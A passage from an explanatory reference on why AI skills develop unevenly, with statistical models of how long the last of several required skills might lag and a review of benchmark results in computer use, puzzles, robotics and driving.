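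- **Physical work.** Robots can already mix and measure materials in some laboratories. Toner's husband, a chemist, does work that involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite fit and making another. She doubts that a system without such experience could give good advice even over a video call.

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan adds that the usefulness of AI tools also depends on the consequences of their mistakes. He observes that tools for writing research reports have been more useful than agents that shop online, because a person can correct a report before its errors have any effect, while a wrong purchase costs money.

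Most of these obstacles limit how much practice and feedback a developer can provide, so they matter most if the contingent explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a model could become a good strategist by practising mathematics. Physical work is a partial exception, because even a very capable model needs a machine to do it.

Toner's argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She does not claim that any of these weaknesses is permanent. She expects AI to improve in most of these areas and accepts that automated AI research might eventually remove the unevenness.

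### A controlled experiment on uneven learning

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires in a large model, so it is hard to say why the model fails. For *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a task in which every step is known. In each round, a small neural network sees four weights in five slots. The total weight in slot 1 determines whether the round is low, neutral or high. A high round switches a hidden mode on, a low round switches it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The mode determines the probabilities for the next round, which the network has to predict. The network therefore needs the total in slot 1 and a memory of earlier rounds, but not the totals in the other four slots.

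After training, Tsiokos tested whether a simple classifier could read each total from the network's internal state. The classifier was right 97–98% of the time for slot 1, the total that the training objective rewarded, and 5–10% of the time for the others, which had become less readable during training.

The network was also uneven at the task itself. Its average error was extremely small, but on some specially constructed sequences its probabilities were wrong by about 0.25. The correct probabilities with the mode on and with it off differ by that same amount, so the network was effectively using the wrong mode. Its mistakes about a round's category were concentrated near the boundaries between low, neutral and high.

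Tsiokos then took a network that computed all five totals perfectly and trained it further on prediction alone. A single update introduced errors in the totals. Supplying exact totals reduced the prediction failures but did not eliminate them, so uneven knowledge of the intermediate steps explains only part of the problem. The networks were tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

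### Why scale may not remove unevenness

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains jaggedness without assuming any difference between kinds of skill. Tasks lie along a line, and the model knows the correct answers at randomly scattered points. Between two known points, *a* and *b*, it estimates the answer at *x* by drawing a straight line. The expected squared error is

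(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. The model is therefore unreliable in long gaps, which occur by chance, even if a very similar task lies close to a known point.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so for someone crossing it, the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, a simple average of the gaps between known points understates the risk that users face.

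Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The model becomes more reliable everywhere, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones. If the number of supports doubled every year, the long spans would reach any given standard of safety two years after the short ones. Greater scale would make both dates earlier, but they would still be two years apart.

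This result depends on new knowledge following the same pattern as the old. Developers would close the long gaps faster by adding training data where a model is weak. If they instead add it mainly where customers already use the model, the relative unevenness could grow.

### What happens to a neglected skill

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, provide a way to express the difference between the explanations mathematically. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. For each skill *i*, some direction of change, ∇*C*ᵢ, improves that skill fastest. The coupling between skills *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

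κᵢⱼ = (∇*C*ᵢ · ∇*C*ⱼ) / (‖∇*C*ᵢ‖ ‖∇*C*ⱼ‖).

If the coupling is close to 1, training one skill also improves the other, as in the deep explanation. If it is 0, the other skill does not change, as in the contingent one. If it is negative, training one skill damages the other. Shu and Wei predict that making models larger without broadening what they train on will leave their skills uneven, and that adding an explicit training goal for a neglected skill will restore it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test these predictions.

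| Explanation | What happens to a neglected skill | Unevenness over time |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | It keeps rising with the rest | Stays about the same or shrinks |
| Separate investments | It stops improving | Grows until a developer pays for the skill |
| Overlapping processes | It improves as far as it shares processes with trained skills | Grows mainly for unusual skills |
| Mutual reinforcement | Other skills pull it up, but its weakness holds them back | Grows at first, then levels off |

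The mutualism example with ten skills shows how strong the last of these effects could be. Suppose all ten skills have equal limits, and then one limit falls to zero because nobody trains that skill. The skill still reaches 63% of its normal level because the other nine raise it, and each of those nine falls by about 7%.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that skills differ greatly in how much they gain from training on other subjects. If the percentages in their table held throughout training, matching the gain from direct training would take about 1.2 times as much training on other subjects for mathematics, and about nine times as much for logic. A developer that neglected logic would see the gap between logic and other skills widen for a long time, even as the model's average score rose.

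A model can also lose a skill when later training leaves it out. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. Most other combinations caused much smaller losses, and training on mathematics, science and logic together produced a science score of 40%. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on all six domains at once usually worked at least as well as training on each one separately. Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss by continuing to include a skill in training, as long as they have suitable data for it.

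If the contingent explanation is mostly right, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly only while growth and investment allow developers to pay for each improvement. Skills that customers want would continue to catch up, while a skill that nobody buys or measures could remain far behind. Under the deep explanation, that skill would improve with the others even if no developer had tried to produce it.

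## From correlation to the delay of the last skill

Language models can share a strong general factor and still have jagged profiles, because correlations between skills don't depend on the average level of each skill. But those averages help determine when each skill reaches its threshold.

### One general capability, different required levels

Suppose that a model's level on skill *j* depends only on its general capability, *G*:

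level on skill *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*G*.

Here the constant *a*ⱼ makes the skill easier or harder for all AI systems, and the positive constant *b*ⱼ is how much the score improves with one more point of general capability. The correlation *r* between scores on any two skills is then exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance, whatever the values of *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ.

Those values do affect when each skill arrives. If a skill has to reach a threshold *h*ⱼ, its required level is

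*R*ⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ) / *b*ⱼ.

The invented scores for mathematics and clock reading at the start of this reference fit this model. If *G* is the mathematics score, the clock score is 0.5*G* − 20. A score of 90 then requires a *G* of 90 for mathematics and 220 for clock reading.

If general capability rises by *v* points a year, the time between the two arrivals is

(*R*₂ − *R*₁) / *v*.

If an index rises 15 points a year, two skills that require scores of 150 and 180 will arrive two years apart, even if they are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1). The S-shaped curves behind the ECI work in much the same way. At 15 points a year, the two benchmarks that require levels of about 152 and 163 would reach their 80% thresholds about nine months apart.

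The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of skill. If reading half the clocks correctly were enough, the required level would fall from 220 to 140, and the distance from mathematics would shrink from 130 points to 50. Faster progress, for example through automated AI research, would also bring the two skills' arrivals closer together, and doubling the speed would halve the time between them.

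The LessWrong post that lists four dangerous skills argues that they will arrive close together because each correlates strongly with overall intelligence. That follows only if the skills' required levels are also close.

A single *G* is a reasonable approximation for most benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, although the lowest was 0.46. The ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks, which raises the correlations somewhat.

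In an older forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson applied the idea of required levels to the whole economy. He treated general capability as "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

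Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold each year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. He thought there was about a 40% chance that the crossing would take more than five years, mainly because AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. He noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than they would need for others, and he expected the tasks in a whole economy to vary even more.

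Some evidence for a shorter crossing comes from the large difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ much less. Davidson points out that such comparisons treat intelligence as one-dimensional. They may indicate how quickly general capability rises, but not how much the required level differs between tasks.

The gap between skills that have not yet arrived also has an upper limit. If the hardest of these skills needs 30 points more than the best current system has, and the best system gains 15 points a year, no two of them can arrive more than two years apart. Davidson similarly concludes that the crossing can be long only if full automation is very difficult.

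### The expected delay when dates are uncertain

Nobody knows what level of each dangerous skill is required or how fast AI will improve, so every skill's arrival time is uncertain. The arrival correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the skills tend to arrive early or late together.

To turn ρ into a delay, assume that *n* skills all have the same expected arrival date, μ, and the same standard deviation, σ. Assume also that the dates follow a normal distribution and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), a statistics paper, splits equally correlated normal variables into a shared part and individual parts. For arrival times this gives

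*T*ᵢ = μ + σ√ρ *Z*₀ + σ√(1−ρ) *Z*ᵢ,

where *Z*₀ and all the *Z*ᵢ are independent and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Z*₀ is the same for every skill. It stands for anything that moves all the dates together, such as the supply of computer chips. Each *Z*ᵢ affects one skill only, and might represent an unexpected difficulty in robotics. Any two dates have only the *Z*₀ part in common, and this part makes up a share ρ of each date's variance, so their correlation is ρ.

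The shared part moves all the dates equally, so it has no influence on which skill comes last. The last skill is simply the one with the largest *Z*ᵢ, and it arrives at

μ + σ√ρ *Z*₀ + σ√(1−ρ) × (largest *Z*ᵢ).

*The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses the same separation in one of its proofs. The next step is to average over all possible futures. *Z*₀ averages zero, and the largest of the *Z*ᵢ averages *m*ₙ, the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal variables. The expected date of the last arrival is therefore μ + σ√(1−ρ) *m*ₙ. The average arrival date of the *n* skills has an expected value of μ, so subtracting it leaves

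expected delay of the last skill = σ√(1−ρ) *m*ₙ.

The formula is a special case of a result in Owen and Steck's *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1962), which shows how to obtain such averages for any ρ from those for ρ = 0.

There is no simple general formula for *m*ₙ, but computers can calculate it accurately. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 0.56 for two variables, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table shows the resulting delays in years when each date has a standard deviation of four years.

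| Arrival correlation, ρ | 2 skills | 3 skills | 5 skills | 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The delay is proportional to the square root of 1−ρ, so it falls slowly at first and then quickly as ρ approaches 1. A correlation of 0.75 only halves the delay compared with independent skills, and reducing it to a tenth requires a correlation of 0.99.

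The correlation could even be negative if developers had to take money and researchers away from one skill to work on another. For five skills the lowest possible value is −0.25, which would lengthen the delay from 4.7 to 5.2 years.

All these figures are averages over possible futures. With five skills, the standard deviation of the delay is about 43% of its mean. At ρ = 0.75, for example, the delay averages 2.3 years with a standard deviation of one year.

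### Shared uncertainty cancels out

In the formula, σ√(1−ρ) is the standard deviation of the individual part of each date. The shared part cancels out, so the delay depends only on how uncertain the skills' dates are relative to one another.

Suppose σ is four years and ρ is 0.75. The individual part has a standard deviation of two years and the shared part has one of 3.5 years. If a forecaster becomes much less certain about the overall pace of AI progress, the shared part's standard deviation might rise to eight years. This increases σ to 8.2 years and ρ to 0.94, but the expected delay of the last of five skills is still 2.3 years.

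A high ρ can therefore mean that the skills are closely linked, or merely that the forecaster is very unsure when any of them will arrive. We can infer little about the delay from ρ without σ. A more useful quantity is how uncertain we would be about the date of one skill if we already knew how fast AI would progress in general.

### How many skills, and the wait for the last one

The delay increases slowly with the number of skills. Going from five skills to ten adds about a third to the delay, and 100 skills would have little more than twice the delay of five. Under this model, overlooking a few required skills changes the estimated delay only modestly.

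However, the overlooked skills may not be typical. *Timelines Forecast*, a 2025 forecast of when AI could replace the best programmers at AI companies, listed the gaps that AI would have to cross. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people are poor judges of which abilities a task requires and tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about. A gap discovered this late is by definition one that AI has yet to cross, so its expected date is probably later than those of the skills on the original list, whereas the formula assumes the same expected date for every skill.

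The last skill's delay behind the average is also longer than the period in which it is the only one missing. A table from the University of Washington gives the expected value of the second-largest of five standard normal variables as 0.50, compared with 1.16 for the largest. With σ at four years, the last skill is therefore expected to arrive 2.7 years after the second-last if ρ is 0, and 1.3 years after if ρ is 0.75.

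With ten skills these two waits fall to 2.1 and 1.1 years, although the last skill's delay behind the average rises. When more skills are required, another one is more likely to be late too. Anyone planning to use the time between the arrival of the second-to-last skill and the last should therefore expect less of it than the table of delays suggests.

### When one skill is already expected to be late

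Forecasters often have reasons to expect one skill to arrive later than the others. In the example at the start of this reference, the expected dates for the five skills were 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2033, with physical maintenance last. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* notes that an exact formula exists for the expected maximum of two normal variables with different means, and derives one for three independent variables. For five, one has to calculate the answer numerically. The table again uses a standard deviation of four years for every date.

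| Arrival correlation, ρ | Delay with equal expected dates | Delay with expected dates from 2027 to 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.75 | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.9 | 1.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 years |

When the expected dates differ, a high correlation no longer removes the delay. The expected delay is at least the gap between the latest expected date and the average expected date, which is four years here. With perfect correlation and equal standard deviations, good or bad news moves all five dates by the same amount, so the last skill stays four years behind the average.

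Raising ρ from 0.75 to 1 shortens the delay in this example by only about two months. Moving the expected date for physical maintenance from 2033 to 2030 would have a much larger effect. People who disagree about the gating argument may therefore make more progress by discussing how far behind the hardest skill is than how strongly the skills correlate.

Even with perfect correlation, the gap between the arrival of two skills may be uncertain. Suppose the best system is now at 120 on the index, and the first skill needs 150 and the second 180. At 15 points a year, the skills arrive in two and four years. At 30 points a year they arrive in one and two years, and at 7.5 points a year in four and eight. If speed is the only unknown, ρ is exactly 1, because the second skill always takes twice as long as the first. Yet the gap ranges from one year to four, and it is longest when AI progresses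 slowly.

### When skills improve at different speeds

The analysis so far has assumed that a lagging skill stays behind by a fixed amount at any given speed of general progress. If skills improve at different rates, the gap also depends on how demanding the thresholds are.

Time horizons show this clearly because they tend to grow exponentially. If the time horizons of two skills both double every four months, and one starts 64 times shorter, it is six doublings behind. It will reach any threshold, whether an hour or a month, two years after the other.

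Real growth rates vary much more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated in 2025 that the horizon doubled about every 3 months on practice papers for a mathematics competition, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR used a different method for driving, so the comparison is rough. The next table shows how long two skills with these doubling times would take to reach various thresholds if both started with a horizon of one hour.

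| Threshold | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 20 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 months | 5 years | 4.3 years |
| 64 hours | 1.5 years | 10 years | 8.5 years |
| 512 hours | 2.3 years | 15 years | 12.8 years |

The two skills start with equal time horizons, and the logarithms of those horizons correlate perfectly over time. But the delay between the first skill reaching a threshold and the second reaching it doubles when the threshold rises from 8 hours to 64. METR therefore expects the date when AI automates its own research, or the economy, to depend on how quickly the last skills improve.

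Extrapolating a slow rate for 15 years is risky, though. Developers may focus on a lagging skill once it becomes the main obstacle to a profitable product. METR had data on very few domains with short time horizons, and says it does not know whether such domains will catch up or stagnate.

### When a skill needs a breakthrough

Some skills may depend on a discovery instead of steady improvement. The simplest model is that the discovery has the same chance of happening each year until it does. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

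Suppose five skills each need a separate discovery, and the average wait for each is four years. While all five are missing, any of them could come next, so the first arrives after 4/5 of a year on average. The second takes another year (4/4), the third another 4/3 years, the fourth another two and the fifth another four. The last skill therefore arrives after 9.1 years on average, 5.1 years later than the average skill.

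That is only slightly longer than the 4.7 years for independent normal dates with the same standard deviation. The gap between the last two skills differs more. It averages four years instead of 2.7, and would still average four years with ten skills or 100. This is because, under this model, time already spent waiting for a discovery does not shorten the expected remaining wait, so when only one skill is missing, the expected remaining wait is still the full average.

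In practice nobody knows the chance of a breakthrough, so a long wait without one is a reason to expect a longer remaining wait. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be 5 or 20 years, which makes the expected wait 12.5 years. If five years pass without a breakthrough, the probability that the average is 20 years rises from 50% to 68%, and the expected remaining wait rises to about 15 years.

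A breakthrough can come soon even if the average wait for one is long. If the average is ten years, there is an 18% chance of a breakthrough within the next two. A missing discovery may therefore cause a long delay on average while giving much less assurance about the near future than a skill that is steadily improving but still far from its threshold.

Some published forecasts are heavily skewed as well. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated how long AI would take to cross each of seven gaps between mastering a set of research tasks and matching the best programmers at AI companies. One gap was learning to work without external feedback, such as ready-made tests. Lifland's median was 6 months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The forecast uses a lognormal distribution, so the mean is about 21 months, more than three times the median. Someone who compared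 only the medians of such forecasts would underestimate the expected delay.

### What four arrivals reveal about the fifth

The correlation also determines how much we learn about the last skill from watching the others. Return to the model with equal expected dates and normal distributions, and suppose that four of five skills have arrived, on average in year *A*. Based on those four dates, the expected date of the fifth is

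μ + [4ρ / (1 + 3ρ)] × (*A* − μ),

and its remaining standard deviation is

σ√[(1 − ρ)(1 + 4ρ) / (1 + 3ρ)].

Both formulas follow from splitting each date into a shared and an individual part. The four known dates give an estimate of the shared part, *Z*₀, which also affects the fifth skill, but no information about the fifth skill's individual part.

For example, suppose forecasters originally expected all five skills at the start of 2032, with a standard deviation of four years. Four arrive early, at the start of 2028 on average, and the fifth is still missing at the start of 2029. The last column accounts for the fifth skill not having arrived by then.

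| Arrival correlation, ρ | Expected date of the fifth, from the other four alone | Standard deviation | Expected further wait from the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2032.0 | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2028.8 | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.75 | 2028.3 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | 2028.1 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

If ρ is 0, the four early arrivals don't affect the forecast for the fifth skill, which becomes slightly later only because the skill hasn't arrived by 2029. If ρ is 0.5, the four arrivals bring the expected date forward by more than three years, although it remains quite uncertain. If ρ is 0.9, they imply that the fifth skill is probably less than a year away.

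If the warning proves wrong, its assumptions become doubtful. With ρ at 0.9, a fifth skill still missing in 2034 would be more than four standard deviations late. It would then be more reasonable to conclude that the skill had always been harder than the others, or that ρ was lower than forecasters had assumed, than to keep expecting the skill within a few months.

### Why *r* does not measure ρ

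The score correlation, *r*, measures how benchmark scores vary together across existing models, while the arrival correlation, ρ, measures how the arrival times of skills vary together across possible futures. Correlations between benchmarks therefore do not measure ρ, however many models they cover. There is no justification for using Epoch AI's median benchmark correlation of 0.73 as ρ in the delay formula, which would give 2.4 years for five skills.

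Either correlation can be high while the other is low. Suppose the linear model is exactly right, so that *r* is 1, and the index is known to rise by 15 points a year. The required levels are unknown, with independent uncertainties that each have a standard deviation of 60 points. Each arrival time then has a standard deviation of four years, but ρ is 0. The last of five skills would arrive 4.7 years behind the average, even though the scores are perfectly correlated.

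The two invented companies, one of which built models only for mathematics and the other only for clocks, illustrate the opposite case. Across their models *r* is negative, but if both buy the same chips and chip supply is the main source of uncertainty, a shortage would delay both skills, so ρ would be high.

In a simple model where the pace of AI progress moves all the dates by the same amount, and the required levels are independent, ρ is the share of the variance in arrival times that comes from the pace:

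ρ = pace variance / (pace variance + required-level variance).

Benchmark scores can help estimate the pace. They are much less informative about the required levels, because nobody has established what score on any benchmark would be enough for an AI system to maintain a power station without human help, for example. If scores are still positively correlated after adjusting for release date, that is some reason to expect a higher ρ, but we have no formula for converting the correlation into ρ.

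Researchers also can't measure ρ directly, because that would require observing many futures and they will see only one. Forecasters have to choose a value by judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic used 0.7 for the sizes of their gaps because they thought the difficulties were probably related. They published no data to support that figure, and said in December 2025 that their whole forecast relied substantially on intuition. They have since replaced the model.

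Their 0.7 also has a different effect from the same value in the delay formula. They assumed that AI would cross the gaps one after another, so the times add up. A positive correlation doesn't change the expected total, but it makes the total more uncertain. With seven equally uncertain gaps, a correlation of 0.7 would make the standard deviation of the total about 2.3 times as large as with independent gaps. In the delay formula, where skills develop in parallel, the same correlation reduces the expected delay of the last skill by 45%.

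A forecaster can work out the ρ implied by their own beliefs by considering how one skill's arrival would change their forecast for another. Suppose two skills have equally uncertain dates, and one arrives two years earlier than expected. Under the normal model, a forecaster who would then expect the other skill six months earlier is assuming a ρ of 0.25, and one who would expect it 18 months earlier is assuming 0.75.

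## How far apart skills have arrived in practice

Past results offer a rough check on these calculations. If AI systems reached a given level in computer use two years after they reached it in programming, that observed gap can be compared with the modelled one.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks from fields that included software, mathematics, science, computer use and driving. It ran no new experiments. It chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, then assumed that the chance of success depends on a task's length:

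P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both *h* and β. For those, METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave time horizons within a factor of two of those from its full method.

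Leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. On two tests of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year. METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for video questions because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

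Because computer use was improving at a similar rate, its delay was log₂(ratio) times the doubling time. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6. At four months per doubling, computer use was therefore 21 to 27 months behind, which fits METR's own estimate of about two years. The doubling time matters more here than the exact ratio. At two months per doubling the delay would be about a year, and at six months it would be between 2.7 and 3.3 years. At Tesla's rate, closing a gap of 40 to 100 times would take 9 to 11 years.

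These figures describe early 2025, and METR considered any single benchmark noisy. It was particularly unsure about OSWorld, where it had only overall scores. The cause of the weakness was also unclear. OSWorld's designers had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined, which suggested that better tools might fix much of the problem. METR doubted that this explained the poor results on WebArena, where a model can read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

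### Computer use reaches the human level

A typical time horizon for software was 100 minutes in early 2025. If computer use stayed about two years behind, in line with METR's estimate, it would reach 100 minutes around the first half of 2027.

OSWorld gives an AI system a Linux computer and a task such as adding page numbers to a document. According to the *OSWorld* project page, humans scored 72.4%, and the best model at launch in April 2024 scored 12.2%. Later scores come from Stanford HAI and *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently such systems work. Others come from two sites that track results, LLM Stats' *OSWorld* and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

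| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| June 2025 | Best agent | 42.5% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Best agent | 90.2% |

The six-point gap that Stanford HAI reported in early 2026 has therefore closed. Scores on WebArena also rose, from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, compared with 78.2% for people.

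The comparison with people on OSWorld is loose, however. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the task instructions in July 2025, after the human result was measured. Correcting faulty tasks can raise scores even if models have not improved. The people tested were also students, who may have been learning some of the programs during the test.

A model with a high score may not be good at using a graphical interface, either. Epoch AI estimates that a system can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so scores much above 90% may not be meaningful.

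### A harder test of the same skill

The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, released a successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is to file an expense claim. To do this, the system has to follow a written guide, find evidence in emails and bank records, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

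Tasks on the new benchmark have 27 checkpoints on average. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint in 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average of 54.8% of the credit per task. It had completed 83.5% of the tasks on the updated version of the first benchmark.

Scores then rose quickly. The next table combines XLANG Lab's results, scores from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard (Snorkel AI supported the benchmark), and Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.1, as reported by the software company Vellum.

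| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% or 44.3% | 68.3% or 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at its highest setting without explaining the difference. Anthropic's own figure for full completion is 39.6%. Steel.dev, which tracks these scores, warns that developers use different versions of the benchmark and that Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for its Fable 5.1 result. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

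Confusing partial scores with the share of tasks completed is a bigger risk. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly the human score on the first OSWorld. But Steel.dev lists that figure as a partial score on a subset of tasks that work offline, so it does not mean that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

Partial scores also poorly predict how often a system will pass every checkpoint. If Opus 5 had a 77.7% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would complete about one task in 900. In Snorkel AI's better result, it completed 44% of tasks, because its failures were concentrated in some of them.

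### How long the delay turned out to be

The two versions of OSWorld make it possible to estimate the delay at two levels of difficulty.

On short tasks, computer use was 27 to 30 months behind software. The best system passed 50% on the first version of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, between June and September 2025. The benchmark's median task takes people two minutes, or 2.8 minutes after METR's correction for tasks that people failed, so the time horizon for computer use was then about three minutes. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes on software tasks for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

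For longer tasks, METR's formula can convert the rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0 into a time horizon. If every task took the median 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, Snorkel AI's two results for Opus 5 would correspond to horizons of about 39 and 74 minutes. The same METR table lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Opus 5 was released in July 2026, so the delay at this level was about 17 months.

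At four months per doubling, a horizon of 39 to 74 minutes in July 2026 would reach 100 minutes between September 2026 and January 2027. This is slightly earlier than METR's comparison implied. The predicted delay of about two years has held up fairly well, and computer use may have caught up a little.

The estimate for longer tasks is the less reliable of the two, because length alone does not explain which tasks are hard. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. A horizon calculated from those short tasks would be well below one calculated from the whole benchmark. If the same is true of Opus 5, its real horizon is shorter than 39 minutes and the delay is longer than 17 months. No model in XLANG Lab's analysis by length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

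By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon on software tasks had reached at least 16 hours, at least 13 times the horizon estimated here for computer use. The difference in ability is therefore large even though the delay is under two years. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems have a similar history. Models' scores on the first version rose from well below the human average to nearly perfect. In Haznitrama and colleagues' comparison, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 10% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

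The third version of ARC-AGI replaced static puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3". Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard software.

In July 2026, Opus 5 had almost solved the first ARC-AGI test but scored less than a third on the latest one. Similarly, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older version of OSWorld but 20.6% on the newer one. Someone who looked only at the older tests would have concluded that both skills had arrived.

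The newer weaknesses did not last long. The best score took more than a year to pass 50% on the first OSWorld and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Two examples cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a score near zero will stay low for long.

### Skills that have moved slowly

Robots provide the clearest contrast. The best success rate on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, rose steadily from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in January 2026. However, the 18 tasks are short, and each method learns from 100 demonstrations of every task.

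Household work is much further behind. In a 2025 competition using BEHAVIOR-1K, a test set in simulated homes, the winning team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and met about 26% of the tasks' goals. Stanford HAI's summary describes the 12% success rate as applying to real household tasks, but real homes may well be harder than simulated ones. These figures come from a single competition, so they don't show how quickly ability is improving.

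Stanford HAI considers data the main constraint on robotics. A language model can learn from billions of pages of existing text, while each new example of robot behaviour requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation. Robots do better when their surroundings are predictable. One made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months at a BMW plant.

METR's figure does not clearly show that AI has improved slowly at driving. It is based on Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars travelled before the driver had to take over, and owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thought Waymo, a rival company, was probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish comparable data. In 2025 Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week without a driver in the car. Tesla's slow progress may therefore be due more to Tesla than to the difficulty of driving. But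 Waymo operates in places with mostly good weather, and people can help its cars remotely.

### When a benchmark overstates a skill

METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, so developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Both effects would make skills seem to catch up faster than they do in real work.

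Effort aimed at a benchmark can raise scores without changing the underlying model. In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a group of AI agents practise with the software before attempting the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. One agent set exercises, another attempted them and saved notes, and a third checked the results. With only openly available models, practice raised the share of 82 offline tasks fully completed from 37.8% to 42.7%.

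The agent that set the exercises could see the instructions for the task the system would later be tested on, so the improved score measures performance after targeted preparation rather than readiness for any new task. Whether this counts as having the skill depends on the purpose. An employer who wants an assistant for unpredictable work would care about the lower score. But someone planning a specific harmful project could let a system prepare for it, so the higher score may be more relevant to the gating argument.

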